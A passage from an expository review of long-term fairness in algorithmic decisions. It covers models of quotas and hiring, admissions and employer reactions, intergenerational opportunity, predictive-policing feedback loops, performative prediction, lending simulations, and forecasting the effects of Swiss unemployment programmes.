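|---|---|---|---|
| Have the skill | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Get the demanding job | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The quota almost doubles the share of B's in demanding jobs, but employers have better grounds than before for thinking B's less skilled. If the quota ended, employers would go back to rejecting B's whose results are unclear.

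A quota is certain to remove the stereotype, however, if raising the standard for a group always reduces the share who get the demanding job, even after counting the extra people who acquire the skill. The two groups can then have equal shares only if employers apply the same standard to both, which leads to equal skills. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest that this happens when the test is a weak indicator of who has the skill, or when acquiring it is a poor investment for the average worker even at the most encouraging standard. They warn that the stereotype might disappear because employers come to think less of W's, which could leave both groups worse off.

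They generally prefer to pay B's a bonus for getting the demanding job. The bonus makes the skill more valuable whatever standard employers set, and a government could phase it out once beliefs had changed. Paying employers to promote B's can backfire in the same way as a quota. But if employers promote no B's at all, a bonus is useless because nobody expects to receive it, and a quota seems to be the only way to make progress.

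Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, workers first choose how much to invest in education, then try to enter a temporary labour market, and later move to a permanent one. Firms must meet demographic parity only at entry, and afterwards they hire anyone with a good enough record. The two groups have the same range of ability, but education costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work.

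Hu and Chen prove that the parity rule leads to a single stable equilibrium in which both groups have the same reputation. To meet the rule, firms set a lower education threshold for the disadvantaged group and so admit equally able people from both groups. The good work of those admitted from the disadvantaged group improves its reputation, which makes education cheaper for its later members. The two thresholds converge until firms would choose parity without the rule.

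Firms can observe education directly, so patronising does not arise. A lower threshold still rewards only people who invest enough to meet it, whereas in Coate and Loury's model, employers can fill a quota with people who failed the test. The result also depends on reputation being the only source of the cost difference. If poor schools also raised the cost of education for one group, a difference would remain after reputations had improved, and the rule might still be needed.

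If firms still want more skilled workers than they have, the new equilibrium makes some workers better off and none worse off than they would be under group-blind hiring or statistical discrimination. Hu and Chen do not show that no worker loses when this condition fails.

### Employers who respond to the admission rule

A policy can also fail because another institution reacts to it, even if people's qualifications stay the same. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) models a college that admits students based on an exam and an employer that hires some of its graduates. College does not change students' ability, and exam scores and grades are unbiased but imperfect measures of it. The employer knows the admission rule and the distribution of ability in each group. The college wants equally able people to have the same chance of being admitted and then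 hired, and it wants the employer to have no reason to consider a graduate's group.

Suppose 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 are able, and the college admits 80% of able applicants and 20% of the others from each group. Admissions then satisfy equal opportunity, but 73% of group 1's graduates are able, compared with 86% of group 2's. Suppose also that 40% of able graduates and 60% of the others get low grades. A graduate with a low grade is 64% likely to be able if she comes from group 1, and 80% likely if she comes from group 2. An employer that requires at least a 70% chance of ability will therefore hire low-grade graduates from group 2 but not from group 1. Able people then have a 48% chance of being admitted and then hired in group 1, and an 80% chance in group 2.

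If the college reported no grades, this employer would hire every graduate, and able people in both groups would have the same 80% chance. Kannan and colleagues prove that a college can meet both goals by withholding grades and setting a high enough admission threshold for everyone. If it reports informative grades and employers differ in how selective they are, it can meet neither goal, except that admitting nobody trivially makes everyone's chances equal. They compare this quick reaction with the slow process that Coate and Loury studied, which takes effect only as new generations of students notice their opportunities and invest.

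### Opportunity across generations

*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) treats each generation as a round. A society has enough university places for a share $\alpha$ of its people. Ability $a$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both a disadvantaged group, D, and an advantaged group, A. A student from D succeeds with probability $\sigma a$ and a student from A with probability $\sigma a+\tau$. The children of a D student who succeeds are born into A. Nobody changes their behaviour in response to the admission policy.

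The planner cares only about the total number of successes, with each generation counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If only the present counted, the planner would require the same chance of success from both groups. But each success in D enlarges A, whose members succeed more often, so the planner may accept D students with somewhat lower chances. It does this only while D's share of the population is above

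$$\phi^*=1-\frac{(1+k)\,\sigma\alpha}{2\tau},\qquad\text{where } k^2=1+2\tau\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\text{ and } k>0,$$

with $\phi^*$ set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and to $1-\alpha$ if it gives more than that. With $\sigma=0.6$ and $\tau=0.4$, the results are as follows.

| University places | Weight of the next generation, $\gamma$ | Preference for D continues while D is above |
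|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 0.8 | 54% |
| 20% of people | 0.95 | 25% |
| 50% of people | 0.8 | 0%, so it never ends |

More places and more patience both make the preference last longer. In the last row, D shrinks towards zero. In the first row, the preference ends while D still makes up 54% of the population. A single standard for everyone then requires a 74% chance of success, but the ablest person in D has only a 60% chance, so more than half the population stays disadvantaged and gets no places. This outcome maximises total success, but a society committed to Rawls's fair equality of opportunity could hardly accept it.

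The formula holds when other forces don't push families towards disadvantage. Heidari and Kleinberg find by computation that when such forces exist, the preference must continue indefinitely. How far it should reduce group D depends on how large D is at the start. In their simulations, if D starts very large, the best policy reduces it only to between 60% and 80% of the population, because a stronger preference would cause too much loss at first. If D starts smaller, that early loss is worth accepting, and the best policy reduces D to below 30%.

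### Working backwards from an equilibrium

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) reverse the usual order by first choosing the equilibrium they want and then calculating a policy that leads to it.

The imaginary bank could do the same. About 40% of its eastern applicants are creditworthy, which is the equilibrium if $s=0.9$ and $r=0.067$. Suppose a small first loan raises an applicant's chance of becoming creditworthy to 0.2. To raise the equilibrium to 50%, the bank needs an average $r$ of 0.1, so each year it must offer first loans to a quarter of the eastern applicants who are not yet creditworthy. After ten years, 49% would be creditworthy, just short of the bank's target of halving the gap. For an equilibrium of 60%, the level in other districts, it would have to offer the loans to five in eight. If a first loan raised the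 chance only to 0.12, the equilibrium would be no higher than 55% even if the bank offered one to everybody.

Rateike and colleagues do this for whole distributions of credit scores. They estimate or assume how scores change after each decision, write the goal as a condition on the final distribution, and have a computer search for a fixed lending rule that meets it. They also require that people can eventually move from any score to any other, and that scores don't follow a regular cycle. Together, these two requirements guarantee that the population reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. If an exhaustive search finds no such rule, the decision-maker learns that the goal can't be met under those assumptions.

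The guarantee doesn't cover the rounds before equilibrium. Using real American credit scores and assumed score changes, Rateike and colleagues compared two lending rules. The first aimed for both profit and equal opportunity, and the second aimed for the highest repayment rate without making a loss. In one setting, the second rule did better on equal opportunity for about 40 rounds and then became highly unfair. If a round is a year, few banks plan far enough ahead to see the change. The method also assumes that people respond in the same way throughout, which is much less likely over 40 years than over five.

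### Why the models disagree

These models differ on whether a fairness measure can be temporary, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about who responds, to what and how fast.

| Model | Who responds, and to what | One round | Can the measure end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coate and Loury | Workers, to the standard they expect; employers, to the skills they find | A new group of workers | Yes, unless employers patronise B's |
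| Hu and Chen | Workers, to the standard and their group's reputation | A new group of workers | Yes |
| Kannan and colleagues | Employers, to the admission rule | No repeated rounds | Not studied |
| Zhang and colleagues | People, to the decision they received | One decision | Not without losing its effect, if there is one stable equilibrium |
| Heidari and Kleinberg | Families' status, to a student's success | A generation | Depends on places, patience and other forces |
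| Rateike and colleagues | Scores, to decisions and repayment | One decision | No, the rule is fixed |

Several of these could be true of the same city. Extra loans might help borrowers get ahead, discourage some people from saving and lead a rival bank to change its rules. According to Gohar and colleagues, studies of long-term fairness typically propose a model for a particular field, show that a biased policy does lasting harm in that model and then offer a fair policy. A policy tested only in the model that inspired it may depend on that model's assumptions, so Elster's warning about convenient models applies here too.

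A decision-maker can check this by changing one assumption at a time and recalculating. The direction of the response is the most important one to change, since swapping $r_1$ and $r_0$ turned a helpful constraint into a harmful one. They can also let $r$ depend on how many people are already qualified and see whether a second equilibrium appears. Adding another institution that reacts, like the employer in the college example, may undo a gain that seemed lasting.

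Speed has to be checked separately because it can't be worked out from the equilibrium alone. With $s=0.98$, raising $r$ from 0.02 to 0.04 moves the equilibrium from 50% to 67%, as in the opening example. But the group reaches only 54% after five rounds and takes 29 to reach 64%. To distinguish this case from the opening example, a bank has to know how often individual people gain and lose creditworthiness, not just what share of applicants is creditworthy today.

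Small changes in the numbers can also change the outcome. In the example based on Coate and Loury, if a bad promotion costs an employer 1.4 times what a good one earns, instead of 1.5 times, employers promote anyone who is at least 58% likely to be skilled, including B's with unclear results. More B's then acquire the skill, and B's as a group catch up with W's without a quota. If the cost stays at 1.5 times but B's make up more than about 9% of workers, employers prefer to meet the quota by rejecting some W's with unclear results rather than by promoting B's who failed.

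The example is therefore fragile, but Coate and Loury prove that patronising equilibria also exist for a range of payoffs and for much more general tests and costs, provided that W's are a large enough majority. Their claim that a quota can entrench a stereotype therefore doesn't depend on the example's exact details. Predicting that a particular quota will do so would require good estimates of the test's accuracy, the cost of mistakes and the size of the minority. It would also require evidence that workers know what standard they will face, since people who don't notice a lower standard have no reason to respond to it.

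## Modelling feedback through the data

A policy can affect later decisions even if nobody changes in response to it, because it determines which data the decision-maker collects. Police, for example, find crime mostly where they patrol. If they plan new patrols from these findings, an early imbalance in the records can persist or grow while true crime rates stay the same.

### Two districts and one officer

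*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as drawing balls from an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

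Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but the records start with two crimes in A and one in B. The next recorded crime comes from A with probability 2/3, which raises A's share of the records to 3/4. Otherwise it comes from B, and A's share falls to 2/4. The average result is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The expected share stays at two thirds for ever, and nothing pulls it towards the true figure of one half. In any single run, the share $x$ eventually settles at a random value that depends only on the first records, $n_A$ and $n_B$:

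$$x\sim\text{Beta}(n_A,n_B)$$

If the records start with two for district A and one for the other district, A has a 75% chance of getting more than half the visits in the long run. If they start with 200 and 100, A's share almost certainly stays close to two thirds, so a longer biased record makes the error more likely to persist. An officer who chose a district at random each day would eventually learn that the two are the same.

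Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime ends up with all the visits. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, so that B has only 52% of the crime. When the records are equal, 52% of new ones come from B, so the officer visits B more often, which raises B's share again.

The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens. By a rough calculation, if each district starts with 100 records and the officer makes one visit a day, B's share takes more than 300 years to reach 60%. The loop runs faster when the rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed each day. The busier neighbourhood should have received 57% of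 the police, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula gives the busier neighbourhood's share as 60%, only three points too high. This assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime at its true rate.

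The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some of the discovered crimes. After discovering one, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the ball has the other district's colour. The chances of adding a record are then

$$\text{A: } x\,\lambda_A(1-x)\qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. Since $x(1-x)$ appears in both, new records arrive in proportion to true crime. For example, if the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and both rates are 10%, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping one in ten of the first and nine in ten of the second leaves nine from each. A police force could also keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

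The correction doesn't require access to the prediction software's internal workings. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system that assumes crimes trigger more crimes, as earthquakes trigger aftershocks. In 300 simulated years without the correction, PredPol's allocations varied wildly from run to run, but with it they fluctuated around the right share.

This corrects for where officers go but not for what they do there. If officers stop and search more people in A, they discover a larger share of its crime, and A's records remain inflated after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovery doesn't follow the true crime rate. They also assume that each district should get police in proportion to its crime, which residents might dispute.

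### Models that change what they predict

In the urn model, predictions affect only which crimes the police see. Predictions can also affect the outcomes themselves. *Performative prediction* covers both cases. Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, call $D$ the distribution map. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a case $z$, its average error in use, or performative risk, is

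$$\text{PR}(\theta)=E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Suppose a bank predicts the same default rate $\theta$ for everyone in a group and charges more interest when $\theta$ is higher. Higher interest makes repayment harder, so the actual default rate is $0.1+0.5\,\theta$. Biased old data lead the bank to predict 40% for group 1 and 10% for group 2, although both groups respond to interest rates in the same way. After one round of lending, the bank observes default rates of 30% and 15% and retrains on those figures. The next round gives 25% and 17.5%, and with further retraining both predictions approach 20%.

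At 20% the bank has a *stable* model, meaning one that retraining on its own data leaves unchanged:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,E_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

With squared error, the performative risk is $\text{PR}(\theta) = 0.1+0.3\,\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$ rather than at the stable model. A bank that predicted no defaults would charge the least interest and see 10% of borrowers default, for an average error of 0.10. The stable model's average error is 0.16, and half of the defaults it correctly predicts happen because of the interest it leads the bank to charge. A bank that started at $\theta=0$ and kept retraining would move away from this better model after seeing the first defaults.

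Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the best model is usually much harder to find, because you have to know how people would respond to every possible model. It is also best only at prediction. If the default rate equalled $\theta$, predicting that everyone will default would be as free of error as predicting that nobody will. Every prediction would also be stable, so groups that started at 40% and 10% would stay there, much like the two districts with equal crime.

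Retraining closed the gap between the groups because the default rate moved by only half as much as the prediction. The general condition, as Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, report it, is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes, and $\gamma$ is that function's minimum curvature. In the bank's case, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

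A cut-off can break this condition. For example, a school might give extra help to a class if its predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. If classes graduate only with help, a prediction of 0 brings help and everyone graduates. The school retrains on that result, predicts 1 for the next class and withdraws the help, so nobody graduates. The predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1 forever. Real responses are less extreme, but Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the chance of graduating jumps at such a cut-off.

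They also prove that, however people respond, a learner can reach a kind of stability by choosing at random among the successive models that a suitable algorithm produces. In the school example, retraining on all past classes instead of only the latest one achieves this. The predictions settle near 50%, and no fixed prediction would have fit the same data noticeably better. This stability prevents runaway retraining but doesn't measure how people fare. The predictions keep crossing the cut-off, so every second class still goes without help, whereas a fixed prediction of exactly 50% would have helped every class.

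Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish self-fulfilling predictions, like the bank's, from self-negating ones, like the school's. An ordinary accuracy check can mislead in both cases, because the bank's model looks well calibrated while it causes defaults, and the school's looks least accurate when the help works. In one of their medical examples, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, and the patient then dies.

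### Responses that ease the conflict between metrics

People's responses to a model can change base rates, and the impossibility results hold only while base rates differ. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, employers use these responses to make two groups equally productive. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes a method that works even if one group permanently finds it harder to meet the requirement, but the method treats the groups differently.

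In their model, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying their taxes in full, before an algorithm classifies them. Complying costs a person $c$, and a favourable decision is worth $r$, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. If compliers get a favourable decision with probability $T$ and others with probability $F$, a person complies when

$$c\le r\,(T-F)$$

The designer first equalises $T$ and $F$ across groups by adding randomness to the decisions, then sets the stakes so that the same share of each group complies. Predictive parity follows because the groups now have equal error rates and equal base rates.

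Suppose costs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 in group X and mean 1 in group Y, both with standard deviation 1. Without any incentive, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. If $T-F=0.5$, equal compliance requires a favourable decision to be worth 2 more to members of Y than to members of X. Stakes of 0 and 2 bring both groups to 50%, and stakes of 2 and 4 bring both to 84%. Equal stakes would leave compliance lower in Y, whatever their size. A lender would therefore have to offer members of Y better terms than members of X after the same approval, and a defender of formal equality would object to that as much as to different cut-offs.

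Unequal stakes are not always necessary. If X's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, the same strong incentive brings both groups to 84% compliance. But if Y's average cost is instead −1, so that 84% of Y comply without an incentive, equal stakes equalise the groups only by penalising compliance, which then falls to 16% in both. This outcome meets all the statistical criteria with equal stakes, but it levels down behaviour because far fewer people comply.

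Somerstep and colleagues encounter a related difficulty. When groups start out different or respond differently, making them equal requires treating them differently, but the static metrics require errors to fall equally on both groups. A single policy has to meet both requirements. If an employer used one policy to equalise the groups and then switched to another to satisfy the metrics, the second could undo the effect of the first, and the employer might alternate between them without achieving either aim.

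Neither result helps with facts that people can no longer change. Penn and Patty exclude past criminal records and medical diagnoses, for example. A defendant can't change their earlier arrests in response to COMPAS.

### Three simulation studies

The examples so far are simple enough to solve by hand. When several loops operate together, researchers usually simulate them. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues released software for this, with three environments based on earlier research. *ML fairness gym* (Listik, 2020) summarises two of them. In one, a decision-maker has too few inspectors to cover every site and must choose where to look for harmful incidents, much as in the urn model. In the other, college applicants can pay to raise their scores, so their scores can rise without any change in ability.

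The third environment extends Liu and colleagues' lending model from one round to 100. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, reports that a bank following equal opportunity gave the disadvantaged group many more loans in total than a profit-seeking bank did, but widened the gap in credit scores. Whether the group was better off depends on whether welfare is measured by total loans or by the credit gap. Although the bank equalised approval rates among creditworthy applicants at every step, the rates over the whole period were still unequal, for the same reason as in the earlier example of good and lean years.

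*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. The study used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore from January 2019, with 20 runs in each of eight settings. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (all of them or only aggravated assaults) and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance.

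PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average difference between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But its distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight. Under hot spots policing with a year or more of data, the distribution became more unequal in only three settings. That method was also the most accurate on the last day in six. A city that judged by the 300-day average would choose PredPol, but the trends suggest that a longer run might reverse the ranking.

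The direction of PredPol's bias depended on the data. It shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods when given assault records, but mostly towards White ones when given records of all crimes, unlike in an earlier simulation of Oakland. Some racial gaps narrowed, but only where police had at first concentrated on one group and were moving towards the other. As that shift continues, the gap can close and then reverse.

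Semsar and colleagues assume that the recorded crimes are all the crimes that happened, that the reporting rate is the same across the city and that patrols don't deter crime. The reporting rate matters a good deal, because in a study of Bogotá that they describe, algorithms overlooked districts where victims reported fewer crimes. Equal police shares may also have unequal effects, since officers may reassure residents in one neighbourhood and frighten those in another.

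**Lending to people who may stop applying.** *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on American census data. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more approvals, so a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually disappears from its data. A learning algorithm chose whom to approve. Palit and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, and the table gives average results for an algorithm that accounts for applicants' responses.

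| What the lender aims for besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Equal approval rates among the creditworthy | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Highest wealth for the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

The second lender soon met its target, which then stopped affecting its decisions. Men started out wealthier and ended up filing about four times as many applications as women, so equal approval rates still gave men far more loans. The share of women who received a loan in a given period eventually fell to 1.8%. Aiming for equal wealth avoided this but reduced profit by about a third. Aiming to help the poorer group left women far ahead of men.

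An algorithm that ignored applicants' responses did much worse. With no aim but profit, it approved nearly everyone and earned only 1.09 million.

The simulator assumes that a default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower no poorer, which strongly favours generous lending. When the lender aimed for equal wealth, almost everyone received a loan at some point, and Palit and colleagues count this as a success. Under Liu and colleagues' assumption that a default hurts the borrower twice as much as repayment helps, many of those loans would do harm. Palit and colleagues present the simulator as a way to compare algorithms, not as a universal method for fair lending.

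### What a simulation can support

*Fair ranking* (2022), a review of research on ranking systems, lists three uses for simulations: studying relationships that researchers already suspect, detecting new ones and reproducing results from real data. The lending and policing studies mostly serve the first two. They show that a mechanism can produce a pattern, and they can identify which unknown matters most. For example, in the policing simulations of *FairSense* (2025), long-term fairness depended heavily on the amount of crime that officers discovered outside the hot spots, so a police force would do well to measure that first.

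They can't establish how large an effect will be in a real city. The wealth gap of 47 depends on invented rates at which approvals encourage people to apply. The imaginary bank could use such a simulator to learn that discouraged applicants might undo its programme, but not to promise that the gap between districts will halve in ten years. Before relying on a simulation even for the first purpose, it should make several checks:

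- Run the simulation with the feedback switched off. If the gap grows just as fast, feedback isn't the cause. Semsar and colleagues describe a policing study in which hot spots appeared in random crime data but vanished once the researchers removed the feedback.
- Try a case with a known answer, such as two districts with equal crime and unequal records.
- Take the numbers from outside the simulation. *FairSense* took its assumptions from earlier studies and compared its results with theirs where it could. It found no earlier work on long-term fairness in opioid risk scoring, so that part has less support.
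- Change the assumptions that favour the preferred policy. In *Simulating Eutopia*, the first one to change would be the harmless default.
- Look at separate runs as well as averages. When Palit and colleagues' lender tried to maximise the lower of the two groups' approval rates among the creditworthy, the average wealth gap was only 208, but the standard deviation was 1,329. Ten gaps that were all positive couldn't vary that much around so small an average, so men must have finished ahead in some runs and women in others.
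- Vary the length of the run and look at the whole path, because a gap that is closing on the last day may be about to reopen in the other direction.
- Test the simulation against a past policy whose results are known but played no part in building it. This is the hardest check, and the Baltimore study shows why: its crimes were real, but a computer's coin flips decided which of them the police detected.

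## Forecasting effects from existing data before deployment

The lending and hiring models described so far assume the effect of each decision, such as the 75 points that a repaid loan adds to a credit score. An institution that has made similar decisions for years can estimate some of these effects from its own records. But it can't simply test a new predictive model on those records, because they come from the way of making decisions that the model is supposed to change.

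*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows how this affects static metrics. In its example, a lender predicts which applicants will own a home within a certain time. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants become owners, and a loan multiplies their odds by ten. In the old data, 30% of low-income applicants got a loan, so about 45% of low-income applicants became owners. A model that uses only income predicts that no low-income applicant will become an owner, which is correct for about 55% of them in both of the lender's groups. Suppose loan officers then use the model to help the poorer group and approve 90% of its low-income applicants. About 76% of these applicants become owners, so the prediction is correct for only 24% of them, but still for 55% in the other group. The model fails a metric that it met in training,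 although the applicants haven't changed and the poorer group is better off.

Error rates and predictive values compare predictions with outcomes, and outcomes depend on decisions. A model that meets such a metric in training will violate it after deployment when the new decisions affect the groups differently, which is likely if the policy aims to help one of them. If the officers had raised approvals equally for low-income applicants in both groups, the prediction would have become equally unreliable for both, and the metric would still hold. Mishler and Dalmasso's proof therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Zezulka and Genin (2024), who conclude in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* that such a model must violate the metric after deployment.

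Demographic parity still holds after the change because it does not use outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend versions of the other metrics that use the outcome each applicant would have had without a loan, and these still hold too. However, a lender could meet any of these metrics without learning whether more people in the poorer group will own homes.

### Prospective fairness

Zezulka and Genin propose *prospective fairness*, which compares inequality before deployment with the inequality the new policy is likely to produce. They leave the choice of inequality measure open, and in their own study they use the gap between women's and men's rates of long-term unemployment.

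Let $G$ be a person's group, $X$ their other recorded characteristics, $R$ their predicted risk, $D$ the decision and $Y$ the outcome. Before deployment, the causal graph contains these arrows:

$$(G,X)\to R\qquad (G,X)\to D\to Y\qquad (G,X)\to Y$$

The score exists but nobody uses it, so it affects nothing. Deployment adds an arrow from the score to the decision:

$$(G,X)\to R\to D\to Y$$

The new arrow can change the outcomes and therefore the gap. Zezulka and Genin prove that, under five conditions, an institution can forecast each group's outcomes with the formula

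$$P_{\text{post}}(Y=y\mid g)=\sum_{x,d}P_{\text{pre}}(Y=y\mid g,x,d)\;P_{\text{pre}}(x\mid g)\;P_{\text{post}}(d\mid g,x)$$

The first factor is how people with record $x$ fared after decision $d$, and the second is how common that record is in the group. Both come from existing data. The third is how often the new policy will make decision $d$ for such people, which the institution has to work out from its plans.

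Suppose an employment office serves equal numbers of women and men and offers one course. Among people with short work histories, 60% become long-term unemployed without the course and 45% with it. Among people with long histories, the figures are 30% and 25%. Half of women and 30% of men have short histories, and the office currently gives places to a random tenth of everyone. Long-term unemployment is then 44% for women and 38.2% for men. If the office instead gives all the places to people with short histories, a quarter of them can attend. The formula then gives 43.1% for women and 37.9% for men, so the gap falls from 5.8 percentage points to about 5.3.

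| Condition | What it requires | An example it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded outcome is the one that the recorded decision leads to | Using one code for two different decisions |
| Unconfoundedness | The records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome | Caseworkers who send the most motivated people on courses but never record motivation |
| No unprecedented decisions | Each kind of person gets only programmes that some such people have had before | A new course, or an old one that admits women for the first time |
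| Stable effects | A programme works as well as before for people with the same record | A course that only helps people overtake other applicants, and so helps less as more people take it |
| No feedback | The people who come forward have the same mix of records as before | A policy that changes who applies |

Unconfoundedness is a strong condition. It holds automatically if a computer makes every decision from recorded data, but in practice caseworkers usually decide. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that the "no feedback" assumption is strictly false, because some people whom the office helps into work will later lose their jobs and register again with different records. They expect the effect to be small because far more people are employed than unemployed. A bank has less reason to expect a small effect, since its loans change the credit records of people who may soon apply again. The formula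 therefore forecasts only one round of decisions, and a bank that wants to forecast the next ten years still needs a model of how people change.

The imaginary bank has never offered small first loans. Its records therefore contain no outcomes for them, and the bank cannot forecast their effects by reanalyzing those records.

### The Swiss study

Zezulka and Genin applied the formula to data on 100,120 people registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They cut the sample to 64,296, mainly by restricting it to German-speaking cantons, and simulated new policies on half of it. Caseworkers had assigned people to vocational training, computer courses, language courses, job search programmes, employment programmes, personality training or no programme at all. In the half used for simulation, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men were still unemployed a year after their programme started.

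To estimate what each programme would do for each person, Zezulka and Genin used a *doubly robust* method. For person $i$ and programme $d$ it calculates

$$\hat\Gamma_{i,d}=\hat\mu_d(X_i)+\frac{1[D_i=d]\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_d(X_i)\big)}{\hat e_d(X_i)}$$

Here $\hat\mu_d$ is the predicted chance of long-term unemployment in programme $d$, and $\hat e_d$ is the estimated chance that someone with this record gets that programme. For people who took the programme, the second term corrects the prediction by its error. If only 2% of similar people took it, each participant's error counts 50 times, because each participant represents 50 similar people. The method then averages the resulting values over people with similar records. It works if either the outcome model or the assignment model is correct. To make unconfoundedness plausible, Zezulka and Genin included data about each caseworker and the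 caseworker's own rating of the client's prospects.

Vocational and computer courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by about 5. Job search and employment programmes appeared to raise the risk by 2 to 3 points. Caseworkers had sent about 18% of people to job search programmes, but fewer than 3% to vocational or computer courses.

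The simulated offices used predicted risk to rank people in one of two ways. Some put people at the highest risk first, as the Flemish employment service does when contacting people. Others followed an Austrian plan to concentrate support on people with middling prospects, on the grounds that help makes little difference to the rest. Each office then assigned people, in ranked order, either to a random programme or to the one with the best estimated effect for them, as long as it had places. Some versions used risk scores adjusted to approximate demographic parity or equal opportunity between women and men. The table gives long-term unemployment in per cent, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

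| Who comes first | Choice of programme | Women | Men | Gap | Gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual assignments in 2003 | Caseworker's | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 | – |
| Highest risk | Random | 42.1 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Highest risk | Best estimated effect | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Middling risk | Best estimated effect | 40.5 | 37.1 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Highest risk, demographic parity | Best estimated effect | 40.8 | 36.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
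| Highest risk, equal opportunity | Best estimated effect | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The "fair" scores left the gender gap as wide as before or slightly wider. Women's unadjusted scores were higher on average because women were more likely to stay unemployed. The adjustment lowered their scores towards men's, which understated their risk and moved them down the queue. Compared with using the unadjusted scores, adjusting for equal opportunity left roughly 70 more women and 70 fewer men long-term unemployed, out of about 32,000 people.

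In Zezulka and Genin's study, the fairness constraints changed who benefited but had almost no effect on the overall rate of long-term unemployment. With the best estimated programme, the rate fell from 41.4% to 38.6% whether or not the scores were adjusted, and with five times as many places the adjusted scores did very slightly better. Zezulka and Genin also write that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but these figures don't support that claim.

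The effect of the constraints also depends on how the office uses a high score. If it withheld training from people at high risk, as some advocates of efficiency propose, higher scores would count against women. The study found that such a policy would not improve efficiency. Giving priority to people at medium risk produced the same overall rate as giving priority to those at highest risk, with a slightly wider gender gap. The gap between citizens and non-citizens, which was 15.8 points in 2003, fell to 9.5 with priority for those at highest risk and to 9.7 with priority for those at medium risk.

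Choosing programmes by their estimated effect lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points compared with a random choice, and by 3.7 points with five times as many places. These gains are probably too high. The study uses the same estimates to choose the best programme for each person and to calculate the results, so choosing a programme because its effect was overestimated also inflates the gain. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they don't account for uncertainty in the individual estimates. In the whole sample, only 858 people had taken vocational training and 905 a computer course.

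### Risk and benefit

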